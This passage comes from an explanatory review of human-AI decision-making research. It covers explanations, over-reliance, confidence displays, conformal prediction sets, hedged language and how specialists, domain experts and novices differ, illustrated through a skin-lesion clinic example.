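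People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The AI was right on 12 of the 16 mazes in this experiment, so compared with always accepting its answer, checking every answer perfectly would add an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high rate.

A maze suits this theory unusually well because a path to the exit proves that the answer is right. Without trusting the AI, anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall. A heat map over a mole may show a dermatologist at once that the network responded to the border, but it doesn't show whether the mole is a melanoma.

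### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people do the checking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine. This technique interrupts quick judgements with a step such as a checklist or a pause.

In their experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. One group worked alone and two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure. The other three groups had a forcing step:

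- They chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Together, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on problems they would have handled better alone. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people reject more correct suggestions. A clinic that used these designs might miss fewer cancers but send more healthy patients for biopsies.

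The participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a forcing step may help least the staff who need it most. A dermatologist with forty photographs to review may well start entering a token first answer just to see the tool's.

The third flat-price experiment also supports asking people to answer first, since seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. But the clinic assistant can't make a useful first judgement about melanoma, so it would be more sensible to ask her a question within her job, such as whether the photograph is sharp and the lesion is on a part of the body the tool accepts.

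### Language models and the evidence behind them

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, which could make over-reliance worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the task.

One study began with visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing picture in a pattern. The 27 participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Only the explanation raised their average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

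A second experiment split 100 people into five groups and used puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working without the AI scored 24.6%, and those with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation or a heat map to the AI's answer did not significantly raise scores. People given written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

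The results were quite different with LSAT questions. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each of the four groups had 20 people. The table leaves out the group that saw probabilities.

| Support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

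People who saw the language model's explanations outperformed every other group and the AI itself. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than that of people who saw only its answer. The AI was right in 60% of cases, and in those cases people with explanations agreed with it 26.7 points more often, which accounts for 16 points of the gain. In the other 40%, they corrected it 20 points more often, which accounts for the remaining 8. The explanations therefore helped people separate good advice from bad, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

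This is the best result for language-model explanations here, but it comes from small groups. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so one is probably a copying error. A larger experiment should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the result.

The difference between the two tasks fits the maze results. An LSAT question is text, so the reader can compare each step of a written explanation with it. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to translate the words back into shapes, much as they had to trace "left, up, right" through a maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure this effort, so it's only a possible reason for the difference.

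Systems can also show the evidence behind an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the model had judged wrongly. For each claim, they could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open two documents the model had based its verdict on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and the third got no real explanation.

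Overall, people used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. When they were given reasons for the verdict, they used 76.1% of the correct ones and 39.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% when they were given no explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly affected how often people used the verdicts.

The explanations did affect how much people read. Of the participants who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have used the explanation partly as a substitute for the evidence. This saves time if the explanation summarizes the documents fairly, but readers who skip the documents can't check whether it does.

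Warren and colleagues think that access to evidence helps people judge AI output more critically. That's plausible, and participants reported using the documents more than anything else on the screen. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much having them reduced over-reliance.

How a system presents evidence probably also matters. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, the documents opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants also knew they had five minutes per claim and that their only task was to check the model, which is rarely true of someone searching the web.

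### From crowd workers to clinic staff

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, and a simulated AI lets researchers decide when it makes a mistake. But either choice can limit how well an experiment's results apply to a clinic.

Crowd workers resemble the new assistant more than they resemble the dermatologist. Unlike clinic staff, they have no patient in front of them and lose at most a small bonus if they are wrong. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests that people with more at stake will check more carefully. But clinic staff have less time to check, so it's hard to predict whether they would over-rely on the AI more or less than crowd workers do.

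The AI in these experiments is also wrong unusually often, in about 20% of the mazes, 40% of the LSAT questions and 50% of the factual claims. Researchers need plenty of mistakes to measure over-reliance with a few hundred people. Someone who sees one mistake a month may stop looking for them, and a half-hour experiment can't detect that. A simulated AI also usually gives a true account of its reasoning, while a real AI's account may be false.

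In a more realistic test published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heat map.

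Advice from the deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps should have been a warning, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. The study was an online survey about written cases, so the clinicians couldn't examine anyone or order another test. But the results do suggest that medical training alone doesn't protect people from bad advice, even when the explanation contains a clue that the advice is wrong.

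*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military AI, concludes that people generally can't absorb long explanations when their workload is high. It recommends saving explanations for quieter periods before a decision or after the event, when they can teach operators how the system behaves. During an operation, it recommends a simple display of what the system is doing and what it predicts will happen.

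Brief reasons can help people judge an AI's advice. The National Academies cite a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which an AI agent showed its reasoning as well as its plan. People's correct use of its advice rose by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. This is a better result than that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations mostly increased agreement with the AI.

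### A check that costs less than the task

Most of these results fit the idea that an explanation helps when it lets users verify the answer with less effort than they would need to work it out themselves. Only the maze experiments varied that effort directly, so for the other tasks this is a good hypothesis but not an established rule.

An explanation also has to help people check the answer, but many only describe how the system reached it. Anyone can confirm that the flat-price model added $350,000 for a third bathroom, but this doesn't show that the bathroom is worth $350,000. Someone who knows the housing market could reject the figure immediately, so how easy an answer is to check depends on who is checking it.

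In the clinic, "the photograph is blurred" meets the condition for the assistant, but "the border is irregular" doesn't. Even the dermatologist gains little from the second reason, because he has to examine the mole and perhaps send it for a biopsy anyway.

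## Whether people use uncertainty information well

When an explanation gives users nothing to check, the tool's stated uncertainty may be their only warning that an answer is wrong. A perfectly rational user could make good use of that warning, and experiments test how well real users do so.

### Turning a percentage into a decision

Hullman and colleagues ask what a perfectly rational user could do with a calibrated probability and with a prediction set. With a probability, the user can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the same rule as for referrals.

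Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have melanoma. As before, a missed melanoma counts as 200 units of harm and a needless referral as 1, so the clinic should refer anyone whose risk is above about 0.5%. The tool is well calibrated and puts 500 patients at 0.2% risk, 300 at 3% and 200 at 25%. The clinic should therefore clear the first 500 and refer the rest.

Suppose the same tool shows prediction sets, which list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Only the 200 patients with a 25% probability of melanoma have it in their sets.

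| What the clinic sees | Whom it refers | Melanomas missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | 0 | 940 | 940 |
| Percentages | The 500 patients at 3% or 25% | 1 | 441 | 641 |
| Prediction sets | The 200 with melanoma in the set | 10 | 150 | 2,150 |

The percentages save 299 units compared with referring everyone, a saving that Hullman and colleagues call the value of the information. The sets make things worse because they don't distinguish patients at 0.2% from those at 3%. A user who had studied past results would know that 10 of the 800 patients whose sets omit melanoma have it anyway, and would refer all 800 too. That brings the cost back to 940, so the sets have no value for this decision. Sets that listed melanoma at 3% or above would do as well as the percentages, but someone would have to consider the costs before choosing that threshold.

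### Choosing from a prediction set

A set also leaves the user to decide which member to act on. In the earlier example, the tool gave a mole a 55% chance of being a melanoma and a 30% chance of being a naevus, but the dermatologist saw only "melanoma or naevus". Suppose he must decide whether to remove the mole today, and considers leaving a melanoma ten times as bad as removing a harmless mole. He should remove it if the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

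Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that he might use:

- He looks up how often past patients with this exact set had melanoma.
- He checks his first impression against the set. If he started at 5% for melanoma, 70% for naevus and 25% for everything else, he might share the set's 90% between the two listed diagnoses in the same proportions. Melanoma then gets 0.9 × 5/75 = 6%, and he leaves the mole.
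- He does the same but also counts diagnoses that resemble the listed ones, such as an atypical mole.
- He treats the listed diagnoses as equally likely, which gives melanoma 50%, and removes the mole.
- He uses the set as a checklist and spends his time looking for signs that separate the two diagnoses.
- He plans for the worst diagnosis in the set and removes the mole.

Hullman and colleagues can't identify a best way to use a prediction set for someone who wants to minimize average loss. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that planning for the worst case is optimal for a very cautious user who knows only the set's coverage. That caution may suit medicine, but it treats a 16% chance of melanoma the same as an 80% chance.

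Hullman and colleagues report that clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues in 2022 described more practical uses. They would use a set to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. The interviews show how clinicians expect to use sets, but not whether doing so would help patients.

Percentages can also lead to worse decisions, even when they are perfectly calibrated. The 55% is based only on the photograph, and the dermatologist may know that the mole has doubled in size since spring. If what he knows is more informative than the photograph, trusting the tool's figure could lead him to a worse decision. If he has no information beyond the photograph, Hullman and colleagues would expect the tool alone to make the best decisions.

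They also criticise the usual practice of scoring decisions by counting right answers. A doctor who follows up a probable melanoma that turns out to be psoriasis hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. Most of the experiments on people score decisions this way, which in effect treats a missed melanoma and a needless referral as equally bad.

### Confidence scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people rely on an AI more when it is more confident. Seventy-two crowd workers guessed whether people in old US census data earned over $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. They made their own guess first and then chose whether to switch to the AI's. Half the workers saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

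Workers who didn't see the message switched about equally often regardless of the AI's confidence. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, as a rational user should. The message worked even when workers had to hand over the case without seeing the AI's answer.

But their final answers were no more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75% of the time, and the cases that made the AI unsure were hard for the workers too. When its confidence was low, they correctly doubted it but had no better answer of their own. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than people or the AI alone, perhaps because people and the AI made different mistakes on that task.

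The assistant is in the first position, so a low confidence figure helps her only if she can bring in someone else. The dermatologist may be in the second, since he can touch the mole and question the patient. The experiment was small, with nine people for each combination of displays. Another nine saw Shapley values instead of confidence, but the values had no clear effect on when people relied on the AI.

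### Prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so the main difference was that the conformal sets were shorter when the model's confidence was high.

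On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers. On the emotions task, for example, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When the researchers enlarged the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated coverage warranted.

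However, the emotion model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it. The same was true of the names task. Because nobody saw the model's percentages, the trial can't show whether sets are better than confidence scores.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of showing people a model's predictions. In the study, 600 people each labelled 16 pictures, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no help. The others saw the model's best guess with its confidence, its ten best guesses with theirs, or a prediction set without percentages. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 pictures with effects such as blur and frost.

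On distorted pictures that were still easy for the model, people scored 89.6% with the single guess, 85.7% with ten guesses and 79.5% with the set. On the hard distorted pictures, people scored highest with the set.

| Hard distorted pictures | No help | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

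The model's best guess was wrong for every picture in the first row and for nine in ten in the second, so people who saw it did worse than people with no AI. The prediction sets still contained the right label for 90% of these pictures because they had grown much larger. This coverage was partly luck, because the conformal guarantee doesn't hold for distorted pictures, and the researchers typically saw coverage of about 80% with other selections of pictures. Many participants failed to choose the right label even when the set contained it.

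A long list may give clues to someone choosing among 1,000 labels. The skin tool has only four, so a set that grew in the same way would soon include all of them. The dermatologist would learn that the tool could not rule any of them out, which is useful, but he would get no help with the diagnosis.

### Misreading the guarantee

Users can also misunderstand what a stated rate means. The 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity, for example, ran from 84.7% to 98.1%. Strictly, the 95% means that about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure. Many people would instead conclude that there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between these two limits.

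Hullman and colleagues cite two studies which found that even researchers misinterpret confidence intervals (Belia et al., 2005; Hoekstra et al., 2014). Scientific training evidently doesn't remove the problem, so a dermatologist who has read hundreds of papers with confidence intervals may well make the same mistake.

With prediction sets, the mistake can be serious. A patient whose group has only 45% coverage may hear that the set is "90% certain".

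The guarantee can also mislead people about how much data they need. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number. If a clinic set a threshold for 90% coverage using only nine old cases, coverage would average 90% over many such samples, but there is a 13% chance that the clinic's own tool would have true coverage below 80%. With 99 cases, that chance is well under 1%.

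### Hedged language

Language models usually express confidence in words, so readers have to infer how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 301 people did this. The participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it. In an invented example, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46% and the reader estimates 95%.

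The researchers call the difference between how well calibrated readers and models are the *calibration gap*. They also measured a *discrimination gap*, which is how much better the model's probability separates right answers from wrong ones than readers' estimates do. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers tended to overestimate accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

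Small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order of the middle three means little. Still, readers may react very differently to "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", even when the writer means the same thing by both.

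In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure" in AI answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that people became less confident in the answers and accepted them less often. A general drop in acceptance isn't much use, though, because people still need to accept the correct answers.

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. People follow 84% of its confident answers and 4% of its hedged ones, as in the table above.

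| Where the tool hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| On 20 answers at random | 54 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| On the 20 wrong answers | 67 of 80 | 1 of 20 |

Random hedges put people off both kinds of answer about equally, whereas accurate ones remove nearly all the over-reliance.

Poelitz and colleagues found much the same with real people. In their puzzle task, a person tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place but cannot see which one it picks. The AI often just repeated the person's vague description. The 210 participants read recordings of such exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece.

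With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and, for wrong choices only, an expression of doubt, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The researchers knew which choices were wrong, but a real AI has to rely on its own uncertainty. That uncertainty was higher for a wrong choice than for a right one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Hedges based on it led people to defer to the AI's doubts but did not improve their decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Participants only said what they would do, so the effect could differ in real work.

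The precise description probably helped, because people could compare it with their own instruction. Models could also respond with a question, but the three that Poelitz and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, did so for only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Clinic staff rarely get to see how accurate the tool is, because they may never hear what happened to the moles it cleared.

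### Comparing the formats

None of these experiments compares all the formats on one task. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose "N times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they didn't show percentages to any group. The evidence also comes almost entirely from members of the public, who are more like the assistant than the dermatologist or the engineer.

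| Format | Evidence | If the confidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("melanoma, 80%") | Members of the public did well with it when the model was reliable | They did worse than with no AI on some hard pictures |
| Frequency ("right 8 times out of 10") | Crowd workers relied on the AI at better moments but were no more accurate | Probably the same risk as a percentage |
| Words ("I'm not sure, but…") | Members of the public rejected more wrong answers when the doubts were well placed | Misplaced doubts can do more harm than good |
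| Prediction set ("melanoma or naevus") | Members of the public did better than with three fixed answers; clinicians described uses in interviews | The set may grow and keep the right answer, or leave it out without warning |
| Rule ("fetch the dermatologist") | Researchers have tested such rules on medical images, which doesn't show whether staff follow them | The user sees nothing unusual |

A refer-or-proceed rule requires the least judgment from the user, because the clinic has already weighed the consequences of each choice. Someone still has to show that the rule is safe. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that chooses clinical actions and tests whether the data support a claimed limit on severe errors. On a collection of skin-lesion images, the method could certify an overall limit of 5% but not 1%. The data included too few severe cases to support the 1% limit,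 even if the method had made no severe errors.

A rule also hides mistakes in the percentages behind it. Suppose the 500 patients whom the tool puts at 0.2% really have a 2% risk. The assistant would see green for all of them and have no reason to call anyone, so the clinic would clear them all and miss 10 melanomas, at a cost of 2,000. Referring them would have cost 490. Yet an error of 1.8 percentage points for half the patients adds only 0.9 points to the expected calibration error, which most engineers would consider excellent. Hullman and colleagues note that this measure sets an upper limit on what users can lose by trusting the percentages, but that limit rises with the cost of a mistake.

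## How the needs of specialists, domain experts and novices differ

The company behind the skin tool could build separate screens for the engineer, the dermatologist and the assistant. This is worthwhile only if the three groups need different things, and labels like "expert" and "novice" may be a poor guide to whether they do.

### Expert in what?

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing users on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish between knowledge of machine learning, of the field the data come from, and of the *milieu*, the physical and social setting in which people use the system. In each, someone can have formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge from experience.

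The clinic's assistant is a novice in machine learning and skin disease, but she knows the milieu. She knows that the lamp in room 2 turns everything yellow, so if the tool starts flagging too many moles there, she may work out why before the engineer does. Suresh and colleagues similarly argue that, more generally, people on the spot are often better placed than developers to notice errors, and that developers rarely suffer the consequences.

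Knowledge can also carry over from one area to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical staff who wanted a basic introduction to AI but already expected its output to be imperfect because they had worked with other clinical technology.

Sorting people by role can also group together people who make different decisions. Some schemes call both doctors and patients "consumers" of a model, although the doctor decides which treatment to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe needs separately from knowledge. They list seven objectives that any kind of user can have, such as improving a model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) finds that tests of explanations in clinical software have targeted clinicians, and argues that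 patients should take part too.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and found many contradictions. For example, studies disagreed on whether domain experts follow an AI's recommendations too readily, even when the systems automated the task to a similar degree. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions partly to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. They want researchers to report participants' expertise in the domain, in data analysis and in AI separately.

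Expertise is hard to measure. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) first recruited data scientists through public forums and got 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, the researchers found that most of these people knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. They had to start again with people from more trusted networks. They also dropped a self-rating questionnaire because nearly everyone rated their own knowledge highly.

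### What a comparison would have to show

Suppose researchers test a short and a detailed version of the skin tool on dermatologists and assistants, and count the correct decisions. The table gives one invented result for the dermatologists and two possible results for the assistants.

| | Short version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 80% | 88% |
| Assistants, result A | 60% | 66% |
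| Assistants, result B | 66% | 60% |

Under result A, the detailed version is better for everyone, so the clinic needs only one screen, even though dermatologists are right far more often than assistants. Separate screens help only under result B. So a study can find large differences between experts and novices without showing that they need different interfaces.

Result B also requires a larger study. With equal groups and a fixed number of participants, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains is twice the margin on the average gain, so researchers need four times as many participants to measure the difference as precisely as the average.

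### Specialists misread their tools too

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well data scientists could use explanations of models. The researchers planted several faults in US census data from 1994 and trained models on it to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and a model. Six had a generalized additive model, a readable type built from curves, and five had SHAP values for a more complicated model. Everyone got a printed tutorial, and the researchers asked questions that should have led them to the faults.

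| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| How to improve the model, judging from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, had replaced some people's real ages | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

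The participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%) on the last four problems, which are faults in the data. The fault in the ages even produced a visible spike in the predictions at age 38.

Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur and colleagues also found, in this exercise and a later survey of 197 data scientists, that people leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it. Some did so when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, though more experienced data scientists were less likely to do this.

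The exercise had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped. But it suggests that the skin tool's engineer would also benefit from plain warnings, such as "an unusual number of patients are exactly 38". It also poses a problem for Rudin's argument, because people benefit from a readable model only if they read it correctly.

More experience doesn't guarantee a better understanding of a model and its explanations. In their second attempt, Naqvi and colleagues compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, who explored data on the Titanic's passengers with SHAP and then answered ten questions about the model and its explanations. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so chance could easily explain the gap.

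Experts formed hypotheses early and consulted SHAP only where it was relevant, while novices studied its charts closely and let them guide their exploration. Naqvi and colleagues see over-reliance as the main risk for novices and rigidity as the main risk for experts. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 on a 7-point scale. These novices aren't much like the clinic assistant, since 21 of the 23 participants had a graduate degree and all worked with data.

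### What an AI background changes

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 crowd workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each of which sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The robots made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed:

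- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One only announced each move, as in "I will move right".
- One showed unlabelled numbers, which were the scores its algorithm gave to the possible moves.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable they were. Overall, participants preferred the robot that gave reasons, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked it. This is evidence against building a separate interface for each group.

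The students and the crowd workers disagreed about the other two robots. The odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher ranking were 2.15 times as great among the students as among the crowd workers, while the crowd workers ranked the robot that announced its moves higher than the students did. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but considered the robot that displayed them more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, but the numbers show only which move the algorithm favours, not why.

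Some crowd workers were also impressed by the numbers, but because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others thought the robot that plainly announced its actions had a stable performance because it did what it announced, although it failed as often as the other two robots.

Ehsan and colleagues measured participants' impressions of explanations without requiring them to make decisions based on those explanations, and the students in the study weren't yet specialists. Still, an engineer and an assistant could plausibly both read too much into "melanoma, 80%", and they would need different advice. The engineer would need to know what she can't infer from the figure about the cause of a fault, while the assistant would need to know that a precise figure can be wrong.

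### Skill in the task itself

A domain expert isn't necessarily an expert in the task at hand. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction among doctors in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, whose title states the main finding. This finding is about correct advice. The doctors who gain most from it might also be the easiest to mislead, so a hospital would want to know how they respond to bad advice.

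Feeling like an expert may itself have an effect. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) had 103 crowd workers look at film posters and an AI's recommendations and decide whether to produce each film. Hood randomly chose some workers to be "experts" and gave them tips that helped them pass a short test, while the others received tips that didn't help. The "experts" then rated their own expertise at 5.14 out of 7, and the others rated theirs at 1.60, although the tips were no help in judging any particular poster.

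The self-rated nonexperts accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, for instance from "likely" to "75-percent probability". The self-rated experts hardly reacted. The evidence is shaky. Hood calls the result significant but reports a p value of 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The test statistic beside it implies a p value of about 0.046, so one of the two figures is presumably a mistake. A second experiment with 157 people had a similar but weaker pattern. At most, these results suggest keeping the display format consistent for people who doubt their own judgment.

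Hood also tested real specialists. Analysts with an average of eight years' experience in satellite imagery counted four-door cars in blurry pictures. Some saw only the AI's count, while others saw a table of statistics for six algorithms, with instructions for picking the most suitable one. Of the 75 analysts recruited, 47 finished. Those with the table made an average of 3.9 errors, compared with 6.1 for those without it.

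This is weaker evidence for giving experts more detail than it looks, because Hood had generated the AI's counts at random around the right answer, so analysts couldn't use the table to tell which counts were correct. The analysts who saw the table also didn't follow the AI significantly more or less closely than the others. The table may have just made them count more carefully.

According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people with more domain knowledge depend less on explanations of single outputs, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. They want a chatbot to give short answers they can act on, while people new to the field also want it to explain the field's concepts. This fits the dermatologist, who can examine the mole himself but cannot see which patients the tool was developed on.

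Interviews with professionals support this. For a 2023 paper also called *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They commented mostly on how a system works, and many wanted to know what data it had learned from. They were less interested in why it had made a particular decision. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, and several said they didn't need to know how the AI works.

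In interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, people in different roles often wanted the same explanations, although the researchers had expected them to want different ones. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, which may be part of the reason. Every interviewee also had a postgraduate degree, so the interviews provide little evidence about novices.

*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo, 2021) concludes, by contrast, that the development team, medical experts, decision makers and the wider audience each had their own concerns and needed different explanations. The researchers followed a Nordic start-up for six months as it built LungX, which scores the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and was meant to help hospitals plan intensive care. But their nine interviews were with seven people, all employees of the start-up. No hospital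 was using LungX yet, so they didn't interview any radiologists, intensive-care doctors or patients.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if needs depend more on the task than on the person. A developer looking for a bug and a manager deciding whether to buy LungX need different information, but either may later do the other's job.

### Measuring usability

Researchers can judge whether an interface suits its users in several ways, each with its own blind spot.

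| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of right decisions | The total can hide over-reliance |
| Time | Seconds or minutes per case | Fast users may have stopped checking |
| Workload | Ratings of effort and time pressure | Low effort can also mean less checking |
| Prediction | How well users guess the system's output on new cases | Users may foresee an output without noticing that it's wrong |
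| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity, trust or preference | Ratings can rise while performance doesn't |

In the apartment-price experiments, the people who were best at guessing the model's output were no better at knowing when to ignore it. Satisfaction ratings can also be misleading. Buçinca and colleagues found that users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

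People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In Hood's experiment with satellite images, analysts who saw only the AI's count reported relying on it slightly more than analysts who saw the table did, but their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's recommendations. Researchers should therefore measure reliance from people's decisions as well as asking them about it.

The right measure also depends on who is using the system. An extra 30 seconds per case does not matter to an engineer tracing a fault, but it adds 20 minutes to the day of an assistant with 40 patients. Satisfaction is probably least informative for the assistant, because she seldom learns whether the tool was right and could be happy with one that sends patients with cancer home.

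### What each group needs

The following table combines the evidence on all these questions. No single study has tested the whole table, and the times are rough estimates.

| | AI specialist | Domain expert | Novice operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find, repair and monitor faults | Decide what to do about one case | Follow the right procedure and notice when something is off |
| Useful reason | Which inputs changed the output, in a form she can test | Evidence he can check against the patient, plus where the model tends to fail | A problem she can fix, such as a blurred photograph |
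| Useful uncertainty | Error rates and coverage by group, camera and software version | A calibrated risk or short prediction set, with a warning if the tool is untested on similar patients | An instruction based on a threshold that the clinic has checked |
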